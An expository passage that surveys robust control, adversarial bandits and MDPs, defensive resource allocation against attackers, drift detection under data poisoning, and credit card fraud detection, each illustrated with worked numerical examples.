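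The engineer sets how cautious the agent is by choosing γ. For a given γ, the robust command is u = −γ²x / (2γ² − 1). It approaches the ordinary command as γ² grows, and it approaches −x, which cancels the whole error, as γ² falls to 1. If γ² is below 1, the opponent can drive the total to infinity whatever the command.

Engineers who cannot write down the equations can still play a version of this game by training a neural network against simulated attacks. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) survey such methods in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* and present them as protection against both deliberate attacks and ordinary differences between simulation and reality.

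### Robust MDPs and the price of caution

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function T with a set of possible ones. The agent looks for the policy that does best if the worst member of the set turns out to be true. For a task with a fixed end, the value of a state s is

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + min over T of Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed in 2005 that an agent can solve this equation backwards from the end, as in an ordinary MDP. Their condition is that the worst case at one state must not restrict the worst case at another.

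That condition makes the calculation easy, but it can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose a checkout has ten steps, each of which normally works 99% of the time but might work only 95%. The agent can attempt the checkout or hand it to the user, who completes 80% of purchases.

| What the agent assumes | Chance that the agent completes the checkout | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is normal | 90% | Go ahead |
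| One step is weak | 87% | Go ahead |
| Every step is weak | 60% | Hand over |

An agent that guards against the worst case at every step hands the purchase over to the user. If nothing is wrong, this lowers the success rate from 90% to 80% and leaves the user to do the work. The loss from caution therefore depends on how many possibilities the agent guards against.

In *Robustness* (2008), the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent offer a rule for choosing that set. They advise policymakers who distrust their own models of the economy to guard against the alternatives that the available data could not yet have ruled out. They measure this with the detection error probability, which is the chance that a likelihood ratio test picks the wrong model when it has as much data as the decision-maker and the usual model and an alternative start out equally likely. A probability of 50% means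 the data cannot distinguish the two models, while a probability near zero means the test would almost certainly have told them apart.

For example, suppose a tank's temperature readings have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the controller must tell whether a constant disturbance of d degrees is present. After n readings, the detection error probability is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below −d√n/2. An engineer who guards against every disturbance with a detection error probability of at least 10% has to allow for disturbances of up to 2.56/√n degrees. This limit is 0.26 degrees after 100 readings and 0.026 degrees after 10,000, so the controller can become less cautious as it gathers evidence.

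The rule works less well against an adversary who is waiting, because past data can rule out only what would have shown up by now. An attack that starts tomorrow is consistent with any amount of past data. The rule has the opposite problem with the undetectable false reports. Their detection error probability stays at 50% forever, so an agent that had thought of them would have to guard against them permanently.

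### Assuming chance until a check fails

Online learning doesn't need a list of possible models. In its standard version, the bandit problem, the agent picks one of K options in each of n rounds. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 but doesn't learn what reward the other options would have given. Its regret is the total reward it would have received by always picking the best single option, minus the total it actually received.

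If each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution, an algorithm called UCB1 keeps regret over n rounds to the order of log n. If an adversary picks the rewards, the lowest achievable regret is of order √n, and an algorithm called Exp3 comes close to it. For a million rounds, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000. But an adversary can make UCB1's regret grow in proportion to n, and the standard version of Exp3 has regret of order √n even when the rewards come from fixed distributions.

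Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) combined the two approaches in *The best of both worlds*. Their algorithm starts by assuming that the rewards arise by chance, checks whether they remain consistent with that assumption, and switches permanently to a version of Exp3 if they do not.

In the version for two options, the agent keeps two averages for each option. The plain average A is the mean of the rewards the agent received from that option. For the weighted average W, the agent divides each of those rewards by the probability it had of picking the option in that round, adds up the results, and divides by the number of rounds so far. W estimates the average reward the agent would have received if it had picked the option every time. The margins depend on C = 12 ln n.

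1. **Exploration.** The agent tosses a fair coin each round to choose an option. After a minimum number of rounds, it stops as soon as W₁ and W₂ differ by at least 24C/√t, where t is the current round. Let τ be the length of this phase and option 1 the leader.
2. **Exploitation.** In round t the agent picks option 2 with probability τ/(2t) and option 1 otherwise. After each round it checks three conditions:

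 8C/√τ ≤ W₁ − W₂ ≤ 40C/√τ

 |W₁ − A₁| ≤ 6C/√t

 |W₂ − A₂| ≤ 6C/√τ

3. **Defence.** If any condition fails, the agent runs Exp3.P, the version of Exp3, for all the remaining rounds.

The top condition tests whether option 1 still leads by about as much as it did at the end of exploration. The other two test whether each option's averages agree, as they should if its rewards come from a fixed distribution. Suppose exploration lasts 1,000 rounds and option 2 pays 0.5 until then and 0.9 afterwards. By round 10,000 its true average is 0.86, and W₂ will be close to that. But the agent sampled option 2 much more often in the early rounds, so A₂ will be about 0.78.

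This version has an expected regret of order √n (log n)² against an oblivious adversary and a regret of order (log n)³/Δ under chance, where Δ is the gap between the two options' mean rewards. The full version handles K options and reactive adversaries. Its bounds are of order √(nK) (log n)^1.5 log K against an adversary and K (log n)² log K / Δ under chance.

Bubeck and Slivkins prove that an adversary who passes all the checks cannot have caused much regret, so the checks do not have to catch every adversary. A failed check also does not prove that there is an adversary. If a shop raised its prices once and then kept them steady, a check could fail and leave the agent permanently on the defensive, even though it would do better to start learning again.

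Bubeck and Slivkins call their algorithm a theoretical proof of concept. Its constants are so large that the two-option version needs about 24 million rounds before it can identify the better option, even when one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. With a million rounds, C is about 166, and the agent could not leave the exploration phase even in this case.

### One rule without a test

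Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, obtained better bounds with a simpler algorithm that never asks which setting it is in. It keeps an estimate Lᵢ of the total loss that each option would have caused so far, where a loss is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent wants to keep low. When the agent picks an option, it divides the observed loss by the probability of that pick and adds the result to Lᵢ. In round t, it picks option i with probability

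wᵢ = 4 / [ηₜ (Lᵢ − x)]²

where ηₜ = 2/√t and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose one of two options loses 0.2 less per round on average. After 100 rounds its estimated lead is about 20, and the formula gives the worse option a probability of 11%. After 10,000 rounds the lead is about 2,000 and the probability is 0.2%. If an adversary had kept the options close, so that the lead after 10,000 rounds was only 100, the trailing option would still have a probability of 22%. The agent explores less when one option is clearly better and more when the two are close, without having to determine why they are close.

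For any adversary, the bound on regret is 4√(Kn) + 1. Under chance, with a single best option, the bound is

Σ (4 log n + 12)/Δᵢ + 4 log n + 1/Δ_min + √K + 8

where the sum runs over the other options, Δᵢ is how much more option i loses per round than the best one, and Δ_min is the smallest of these gaps. With two options, a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the agent's regret is at most about 5,660 against an adversary and 410 under chance. Zimmert and Seldin suspect that the result also holds when several options tie for best, but their proof does not cover that case.

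The algorithm also handles mixtures of the two settings. If an adversary tampers with otherwise random rewards, the extra regret grows no faster than the total amount of tampering.

In one of their experiments, the average losses of all options changed over time but the gaps between them stayed the same. The regret of UCB1 grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, as did that of Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each option with the probability that it is best. Tsallis-INF's regret grew only logarithmically. Such changes can happen without an adversary, for example when all the shops in a town raise and lower their prices with the seasons.

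### The limit against reactive adversaries

Zimmert and Seldin's bounds apply to pseudo-regret, which compares the agent with the option that does best on average over many repetitions of the game. Expected regret compares the agent with the option that did best in each repetition, then averages the differences. Suppose two options each give a reward of 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin for 10,000 rounds. Every policy has a pseudo-regret of zero, because both options are equally good on average. But one option will almost always give more total reward than the other in a single game, so the expected regret is about 28.

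Expected regret is never smaller than pseudo-regret, so an upper bound on pseudo-regret does not limit expected regret, as *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) points out. The two are equal against an oblivious adversary, which fixes all the rewards in advance, but they can differ greatly against a reactive one.

Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, prove how far. Take any algorithm whose pseudo-regret under chance is at most of order (log n)^β, with β below 2. For any exponent α below 1 and any ε above 0, there is a reactive adversary that causes an expected regret of at least

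n^(α−ε)/128 − 3√(n log n)

once n is large enough. This can grow almost in proportion to n.

The proof relies on how rarely such an algorithm explores. Option 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and option 2 gives 3/8 on average. The adversary divides the game into phases, each three times as long as the one before. An algorithm with so little regret must have at least one phase in which it tries option 2 only a few times. In that phase, the adversary raises option 2's average reward to 5/8. If the agent tries option 2 too rarely to notice, the adversary leaves the reward high, and the agent loses 1/8 per round by staying with option 1. If the agent starts to pick option 2 more often, the adversary lowers the reward again, so the agent cannot benefit from its discovery.

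An oblivious adversary cannot lower the reward in response to what the agent does, so an agent that noticed the change would earn more than it could from either option alone. Those gains could offset its losses in the games where it noticed nothing. Auer and Chiang's algorithm uses this and has pseudo-regret of order log n under chance and √(n log n) against an adversary. The lower bound does not rule out Bubeck and Slivkins's full version, because its regret under chance is of order (log n)². An agent that wants protection from reactive adversaries in the stronger sense therefore has to explore more, which increases its regret even when nobody is attacking.

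The conflict is sharper if only a final decision counts, as when an agent tries several suppliers for a year and then signs a contract with one. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2018) shows that trying the options uniformly at random is close to the best possible strategy against an adversary. If the results vary by chance instead, an agent should concentrate on the leading contenders. With 100 options, one of them 0.01 behind the best and the rest 0.1 behind, the paper's measures of difficulty imply that uniform sampling needs roughly 50 times as many trials. The paper also proves that for some problems no agent can be optimal in both settings. Its main results have been formalised by the researchers in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

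### MDPs with adversarial rewards

The shopping agent's choices affect which options come next, so its problem is closer to an MDP than to a bandit problem, where choices have no such effect. Research on adversarial MDPs usually divides time into T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. For the shopping agent, an episode could be one purchase. The agent's regret is its extra loss compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight.

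If an adversary chooses new losses for every episode but the transition function stays the same, a given policy visits each page as often in one episode as in another, and only the losses change. The agent can learn the transitions once and keep its regret to the order of √T. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, reduced the regret bound to the order of H√(SAT), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bounds were larger by a factor of √S or H^1.5.

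This result describes how regret grows in the very long run. The full bound has a second term of order H²S³A² × max(SA, H²), which does not depend on T. For a checkout with 10 steps, 50 pages and 5 actions, that term is about 80 billion before constants and logarithms. This is more than the agent could lose in 7 billion purchases.

Some algorithms for MDPs also do well in both settings. In *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond*, Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023) describe a general way to build such algorithms from ones designed for the worst case. The method chooses one policy as the favourite and runs an algorithm that has stronger guarantees if the favourite is best. If the algorithm picks a different policy more than half the time over a long enough period, that policy becomes the favourite and the algorithm restarts. For MDPs, this gives regret of order √T when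 losses are adversarial and (log T)³ when they are random, leaving out other factors. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites earlier work that reached (log T)² in the random case.

### MDPs with adversarial transitions

The thief with the copied shop changes the transitions, so the same policy can reach different pages in different episodes. The agent can therefore no longer learn the routes once and reuse them.

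*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proves that this can be as hard as a bandit problem with 2^H options, even if each step has only two states and two actions. With H = 20 steps, that is more than a million options. In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023), Jin, Rouyer and colleagues add that a good guarantee is computationally hard to achieve even if the agent sees the whole transition function after each episode.

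Part of the difficulty comes from comparing the agent with the best policy in hindsight. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) describes a game in which the agent and an opponent each choose 0 or 1 at each of H steps, and the agent wins if it matches the opponent's final choice. The opponent picks its whole sequence at random each time, so no agent can win more than half the games on average. But the opponent rarely repeats its opening moves until the number of games approaches 2^H, so a policy chosen in hindsight could use those moves to look up the final one and win nearly every game. The agent's regret is therefore close to half the number of games, even though the opponent plays at random.

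In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) establish how well an agent can do against this demanding benchmark. They first show that the best policy may have to remember earlier steps. In their example, the transitions alternate between two patterns, and an early step reveals which one applies. A policy that remembers that step loses nothing, while the best policy that looks only at the current state loses 0.4 per episode. Their algorithm therefore learns about whole sequences of states and actions, and its regret is of order √((SA)^H T), where S and A now count the states and actions at each step. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. With five pages and three actions at each of ten steps, (SA)^H is about 577 billion, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has completed at least that many episodes.

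Weaker adversaries allow more practical bounds. Jin and colleagues measure how far the transitions in each episode depart from a fixed transition function, then add up these departures. Over T episodes, their algorithm's regret is of order √T plus this total, even if the agent does not know the total in advance. If a thief swaps a page in 1% of a million episodes, the total is at most 20,000. If the thief swaps a page in every episode, the total grows in proportion to T and the bound is no longer useful.

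Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, consider a system that is vulnerable only at certain steps, such as a network with one insecure router. The adversary can do anything at those steps in every episode, while the other steps keep their usual probabilities. The algorithm separates what the adversary controls (where the vulnerable step leads) from what stays the same (how the episode continues from there). If λ consecutive steps are vulnerable, the regret is of order H√((SA)^(λ+1) T), which is exponential in λ but not in H. For the ten-step checkout with one vulnerable step, the bound becomes useful after a few hundred episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, instead of 577 billion. The agent has to know which step is vulnerable, but another version of the method works without that knowledge and has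 regret of order T^(2/3).

The "pay" button is an obvious candidate for the shopping agent's vulnerable step. Knowing where an adversary could act can therefore help the agent much more than knowing whether one has.

### What regret leaves out

In some repeated problems, one policy can achieve low regret whether a change is natural or engineered. But regret compares the reward from each choice with the reward another choice would have earned at that moment, given everything the agent had already done. It does not account for how the adversary would have behaved if the agent had acted differently from the start.

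Arora and colleagues give an extreme example in which an adversary responds only to the agent's first action. If the agent starts with a particular option, every option causes a loss of 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, no option causes any loss. An agent that starts with the wrong option loses 1 in every later round but has no regret, because no other choice in those rounds would have helped. An agent could even keep its regret low by provoking the adversary into making all the alternatives equally bad.

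Policy regret compares the agent's loss with what it would have been if the agent had made the same fixed choice from the beginning and the adversary had responded to that choice. It also differs from ordinary regret when the environment is friendly. In the green room of the friend-or-foe environment, an agent that tosses a coin finds the reward half the time. Its ordinary regret is about zero, because always opening the left box would also have found half of the rewards if the friend had left them where they were. But if the agent had always opened the left box, the friend would have put every reward there, so the agent's policy regret is about half a reward per round.

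No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every reactive adversary, because the agent may not know which first action to avoid. A guarantee is possible if the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues make an ordinary bandit algorithm repeat each choice for a batch of rounds longer than m, so that for most of the batch the adversary is reacting only to that choice. The policy regret is then of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for ordinary regret. In the green room, batches would give the friend time to catch up, and the agent could discover that consistency works better.

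*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) reduces policy regret to the order of √T in games where the agent sees only part of the state. The algorithm learns separate models of the world and of the adversary's responses. It follows one policy for a long stretch and stops early if the data contradict its model. The result assumes that the adversary has limited memory and that small changes in the agent's policy cause only small changes in the adversary's behaviour. These assumptions exclude a website that permanently bans the agent after one suspicious click.

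A thief who obtains a password also violates the memory assumption. Once the agent has typed the password into the wrong page, the thief can use it from then on, however well the agent behaves. Tsallis-INF would still try a page that had done badly for 10,000 rounds about once every 440 rounds, which is reasonable if a mistake wastes one cup of coffee but not if it exposes a bank account. Changing the password after a mistake limits the thief's memory in practice, because the stolen copy stops working.

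## When the best response depends on the cause

No single plan for spending a limited protection budget does well against both chance and a strategic opponent. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) work out how a defender should divide such a budget among several sites. The defender should concentrate the money where it prevents the most damage on average if the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site if the threat is a strategic opponent. Neither plan matches the common practice of giving each site a proportional share.

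Suppose a company has two warehouses and six units of protection. Without protection, a disaster would cost $10 million at the first warehouse and $6 million at the second. Each unit lowers the loss at its site by $1 million. A flood would hit the first warehouse with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8. A unit therefore saves $0.2 million on average at the first and $0.8 million at the second, so all six units should go to the second. The expected loss from a flood is then 0.2 × 10 = $2 million.

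An arsonist who faced the same defences would burn down the first warehouse and cause a loss of $10 million. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give the best allocation against such an opponent:

xᵢ = (bᵢ − θ) / aᵢ

Here bᵢ is the loss at site i without protection, aᵢ is how much each unit of protection reduces that loss, and xᵢ is the number of units the site receives. A site where the formula gives a negative number receives nothing. The defender picks the θ that uses up the budget. For the warehouses, (10 − θ) + (6 − θ) = 6, so θ = 5. The first warehouse gets five units and the second gets one, and the arsonist would cause a $5 million loss at either.

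| Units at the first and second warehouse | Expected loss from a flood ($ million) | Loss from an arsonist ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 and 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.75 and 2.25 (in proportion to value) | 4.25 | 6.25 |

The formula can spread the money unequally. With four units or fewer, it would put all of them in the first warehouse.

If the company does not know which threat it faces, let q be the probability of arson. The flood plan has an expected loss of 10q + 2(1 − q), and the arson plan has a loss of 5 either way. The arson plan is better whenever q is above 37.5%, so the company should prepare for arson even if a flood is somewhat more likely.

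Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, studied this kind of uncertainty using estimated losses for 47 US urban areas. In their model, a strategic attacker sees the defences and strikes where the expected loss is greatest, while a non-strategic attacker chooses targets with fixed probabilities. They found that wrongly assuming a strategic attacker usually leads to smaller losses than wrongly assuming a non-strategic one, even when the attacker is much more than 50% likely to be non-strategic. But they assume that the government knows those fixed probabilities and that the attacker values each target as the government does.

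### What the attacker can find out

The best defence also depends on what the attacker will learn before striking. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which an attacker can carry out one of two plans. Both sides believe that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. A successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting either toll to 200,000.

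Probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed for hazards such as reactor accidents, combines the probabilities of harmful events with their consequences. Applied here, it predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should defend against B. This is correct if the attacker learns nothing more, because defending against B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves an expected 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

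Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it will, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Defending against B again saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defence now saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Concentrating is still right if the research reveals little. Brown and Cox give a case in which the research changes B's chance of success to either 0.8 or 0.4 and A's to either 0.35 or 0.25. Even at 0.4, B is a better choice than A, so the attacker always chooses B. In another case, the attacker learns exactly which plans will work and prefers A if both will. The table includes the lives saved in that case, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures.

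| What the attacker learns | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Lives saved by defending against B | Lives saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or too little to matter | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies can choose the minimax defence, as Brown and Cox recommend. Here that is splitting, which leaves at most 144,000 expected deaths in any row, while defending against B leaves up to 342,000.

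Records of past attacks can also mislead the defender. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, 46% of type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11% of type B attacks, because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of type B. Both groups did better with B. Elite attackers succeeded 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, and ordinary attackers succeeded 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. If the defender concludes from the overall rates that A is the greater danger and strengthens its protection against A, and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

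Publishing a risk ranking can change the likelihood of an attack, but not of a flood. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who reads the list might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The third attack then becomes the most likely, whatever order the experts chose. A less confident attacker might instead copy the attack that the experts rank as most likely to succeed. The ranking would then come true, but a random ranking would have come true too.

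### The case for ordinary risk analysis

Brown and Cox were responding to a 2010 paper by Barry Ezell and colleagues, who defended probabilistic risk assessment as a useful first estimate of terrorism risk. Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the assessor knows, so probabilities about terrorists are not fundamentally different from probabilities about reactors.

The example with the two plans does not refute this. An assessor who expected the attacker to research B would give A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.6, and ordinary multiplication would then show that splitting the defence is better. Brown and Cox accept that an analyst can model what the attacker will learn, for instance with a decision tree, but they object to having experts estimate the attacker's choice from the defender's information alone. The published ranking is harder for Ezell and colleagues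 to answer, because no ranking can be accurate if the attacker reads it and always picks the middle entry.

An analysis published by the National Academies starts with the defender's possible investments and works out the attacker's best response to each. The answers also indicate which attacks the intelligence services should watch for after the defender has invested.

Shan and Zhuang report complaints that game theory overestimates terrorists' knowledge and computing ability, and that it often protects against only the few most damaging attacks. They regard game theory and risk analysis as complementary, since risk analysis can estimate the consequences of an attack and game theory can predict how the attacker will respond to a defence.

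### Learning from the change or refusing to

An agent that learns from experience faces a similar choice when its data change. It should learn from a lasting natural change, because otherwise its old model will keep making mistakes. If an adversary planted the change, learning from it serves the adversary's aim. The agent should still learn from an operator's update once it has confirmed that the operator made it.

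The agent can often freeze its model while someone investigates. Suppose an outdated model causes a loss of 1 per day after a natural change and none after a planted one, while learning from planted data causes a loss of 100. If the change has a 10% chance of being planted, learning from it immediately has an expected loss of 10. Freezing has an expected loss of 0.9 per day, so it is better if the investigation takes less than about 11 days. The losses from a permanent freeze would eventually exceed those from the attack.

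Standard drift detectors do not distinguish planted changes from natural ones. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, built one meant to detect genuine drift and resist planted drift. They consider two ways an attacker may poison a learning system, that is, feed it false data. The attacker may corrupt individual examples, for instance by mislabeling them, or supply a group of consistent false examples that look like a new pattern.

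Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of the data and uses it to reconstruct each new example. A large reconstruction error means the example does not fit what the network has learned. The detector tracks the trend of this error from batch to batch and signals a drift when the earlier trend no longer helps predict the later one. Two additions protect the network while it learns by limiting the influence of examples with extreme errors and switching off inputs that look corrupted.

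Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on 12 data streams, each with up to 25% wrong labels or up to 100 planted patterns of 250 examples. They report that it beat five standard detectors on every stream. With enough planted patterns, each standard detector caused its classifier to do worse than random guessing. Limiting extreme errors helped most against wrong labels, and switching off corrupted inputs helped most against planted patterns. The size of the advantage is hard to judge from their summary score, because lower values are better under its formula but they treat higher values as better in their tables.

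The 100 planted patterns were also small, with 25,000 examples in total, or 2.5% of the shortest streams. Korycki and Krawczyk expect attacks to come and go and make up a small part of the data, and genuine changes to become more and more common. An attacker who supplied growing amounts of false data for months would not fit that description. The attacks in the tests were random wrong labels and computer-generated patterns, which did not adapt to the detector.

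Learning can fail even when the labels are correct, if the attacker keeps changing methods. *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rivas and Piplai, 2026) studied a classifier that sorts network traffic into harmless and malicious. Several attacking programs learned to alter malicious packets so that the classifier would let them through. Each earned a reward for evading the classifier and for altering packets differently from the others. They attacked in turn, and after each attack a defending program chose one of four ways to retrain the classifier.

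| Attacker | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| Second | 96% | 35% | 92% |
| Third | 99.5% | 7% | 88% |
| Fourth | 94% | 4% | 92% |

Retraining restored most of the accuracy each time, but accuracy collapsed again with the next attacker. When Rivas and Piplai tested the classifier on altered and ordinary traffic together, its accuracy fell less, to 45% after the fourth attack. They conclude that the classifier adapts mainly to attacks it has already seen and remains vulnerable to new ones.

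Another test by Rivas and Piplai suggests that rotating the attackers may not be why retraining fails. A single attacker that struck three times, with retraining after each attack, reduced accuracy to 89%, then 32%, then 5%. The first three rotating attackers did almost the same damage. Rivas and Piplai report no test with a frozen classifier, so their results do not show whether it would have been better or worse not to retrain.

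### When the attacker exploits the response

A response that is sensible after a natural fault can give an attacker a new way to do harm. Suppose a factory stops its production line whenever a safety alarm sounds. Harmless faults set off the alarm on one day in 100, and each stop costs $50,000, so false alarms cost an average of $500 a day. An attacker who can set off the alarm every day can raise that to $50,000 a day without touching the machinery. An attacker could use the faked heater fault described earlier in this way against a plant that shuts down automatically.

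Slowing the line instead of stopping it would cost the factory $5,000, and the attacker could cause no more than a tenth of the damage. But the slower line would also have to be safe during a real fault. Making the alarm less sensitive is a good response to a noisy sensor, but an attacker might cause false alarms to prompt that change, then strike when the alarm no longer sounds.

Korycki and Krawczyk describe the same problem in systems that learn. Planted data can set off the drift detector and force the system to retrain for no reason, which uses computing power and makes the model less accurate. Many systems also ask human experts to label the most unusual examples. An attacker can waste the experts' time with planted examples, even if the experts recognise every one as false.

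Fixed thresholds are another weakness. If an agent asks its user to confirm every charge above a certain amount, a thief can stay just below it. A thief who doesn't know the amount can find it with test charges, each of which halves the remaining range. About ten are enough to find a threshold of up to $1,000 to the nearest dollar.

Brown and Cox consider an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some level. The success rate of such attacks depends on the attacker's patience as well as the strength of the defence, so a defender cannot estimate it from the defence alone.

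### Randomising, secrecy and deterrence

Randomising a threshold makes it harder to exploit. Suppose an agent draws a new threshold at random between $0 and $100 for each charge, instead of always using $50. Suppose also that billing errors and ordinary purchases each have an equal chance of being any amount up to $100, and that a check always catches a wrong charge. With either the fixed or the random threshold, the agent checks half of the ordinary purchases on average.

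| Rule | Average loss per billing error | Expected loss per theft if the thief knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Check charges above $50 | $12.50 | $50 |
| Check charges above a random amount | $16.67 | $25 |

Under either rule, the thief does best by charging $50. The fixed rule always lets this charge through, while the random rule catches it half the time. But randomising increases the loss from billing errors by a third, because the agent sometimes checks a small charge and lets a large one pass.

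Secrecy likewise matters only against someone who would use the information, and even then it may not help. In the warehouse example, an arsonist who knows that one site has five units and the other has one still cannot cause a loss of more than $5 million. Secrecy becomes valuable if the company has a single guard, who can prevent all losses but only at one warehouse at a time. If the guard is always at the first, the arsonist burns down the second, and the company loses $6 million. If the company sends the guard to the first warehouse with probability 0.625, the expected loss is $3.75 million wherever the arsonist strikes. The company can publish that probability but must keep each night's choice secret.

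A defence can't deter attackers if it is kept secret from them. Brown and Cox point out that deterrence plays no part in risk assessment for safety systems but is important in security. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker and an attempt costs 2. The attacker will try only if the chance of success is above 20%, so a visible defence that lowers the chance from 30% to 19% stops the attacks completely. If the same defence lowered the chance of damage from a fault by the same amount, a 19% chance of damage would remain.

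Deterrence can also backfire. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models an attacker who chooses how much effort to make. In this model, a stronger defence can lead the attacker to make less effort, because an attack has become less profitable, or more, to make up for the lower chance of success. A defender who assumes the attacker's effort is fixed may therefore overestimate what the defence will achieve.

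### Responses that suit both causes

An attacker can also move to a different target. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a defender with a single target would protect it against attack. If there is a second target that the attacker values much more, the best plan is to protect the first only against natural disaster and the second only against attack. More generally, they conclude that strengthening separate targets against attack becomes less worthwhile as the number of targets grows. Protection from natural disasters and measures that work in any emergency then become relatively more valuable.

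An agent can also look for responses that work whether a change is engineered or natural. The table compares six common responses, using an adversary's attack as the engineered cause.

| Response | If the change is natural | If an adversary made it | Suits both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Often works if the fault is temporary | Gives the adversary another opportunity, unless the agent uses a route the adversary does not control | No |
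| Fall back to a safer, more limited mode | Keeps essential work going at some cost | Limits the damage, provided that the adversary cannot interfere with the fallback and gains little by triggering it | **Yes** |
| Retrain | Right if the change will last | Teaches the agent what the adversary wants if the data are planted, and may not prepare it for the next attack | No |
| Freeze the model | Leaves it increasingly out of date | Keeps planted data out | Only briefly |
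| Randomise | Usually gives up some reward | Makes the agent harder to predict | No |
| Report | Lets someone repair the fault | Lets someone investigate, provided that the adversary cannot flood them with false reports | **Yes** |

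## Fraud detection, where both kinds of change arrive together

A bank that issues payment cards sees natural and engineered changes at the same time, in the same stream of payments. Customers change how they shop, and thieves change how they use stolen cards.

### From payment to label

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a typical system as five layers:

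1. The **terminal** checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active.
2. **Blocking rules** refuse payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. A realistic example is a rule against internet payments to unsecured websites.
3. **Scoring rules** compare each authorised payment with the cardholder's history. If someone uses a card on two continents within an hour, the second payment might get a fraud score of 0.95.
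4. A **statistical model**, trained on past payments, estimates the probability of fraud.
5. **Investigators** look at the most suspicious payments, call the cardholders, and block the card if they confirm a fraud.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that checks made during a payment have to finish within about 100 milliseconds, while later checks can take much longer. In the system studied, investigators or cardholders had got only 1% of the compromised cards blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the others took up to ten days.

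The bank learns from labels, which record whether each payment was genuine or fraudulent. Investigators can label only a few payments a day. For the rest, the bank waits for cardholders to complain, and after a period such as a month it counts every undisputed payment as genuine.

Frauds made up about 0.2% of the payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, 200 of them fraudulent, and a new trick adds 100 frauds a day. The daily total rises by 100 payments, which is well within its random variation of about 300. If the bank knew immediately which payments were fraudulent, the rise from 200 frauds to 300 would be obvious, because that number randomly varies by only about 14. But if the existing rules and model miss the new trick, the bank learns of these frauds only when cardholders read their statements.

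The early labels are also unrepresentative, because they come from payments that the system already found suspicious. A bank that refuses every payment to a certain shop never learns how many were honest. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from simple delay. If the delay doesn't depend on the model's decision or the label, the bank's estimate of its own accuracy is merely out of date, but if either one affects which labels arrive, the estimate is biased.

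Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore train one model on the investigators' recent answers and another on the complete but older labels, then average the two models' fraud probabilities. This gives the recent answers more weight than they would have in a single pool, where the older labels would far outnumber them.

### A lockdown and a new trick

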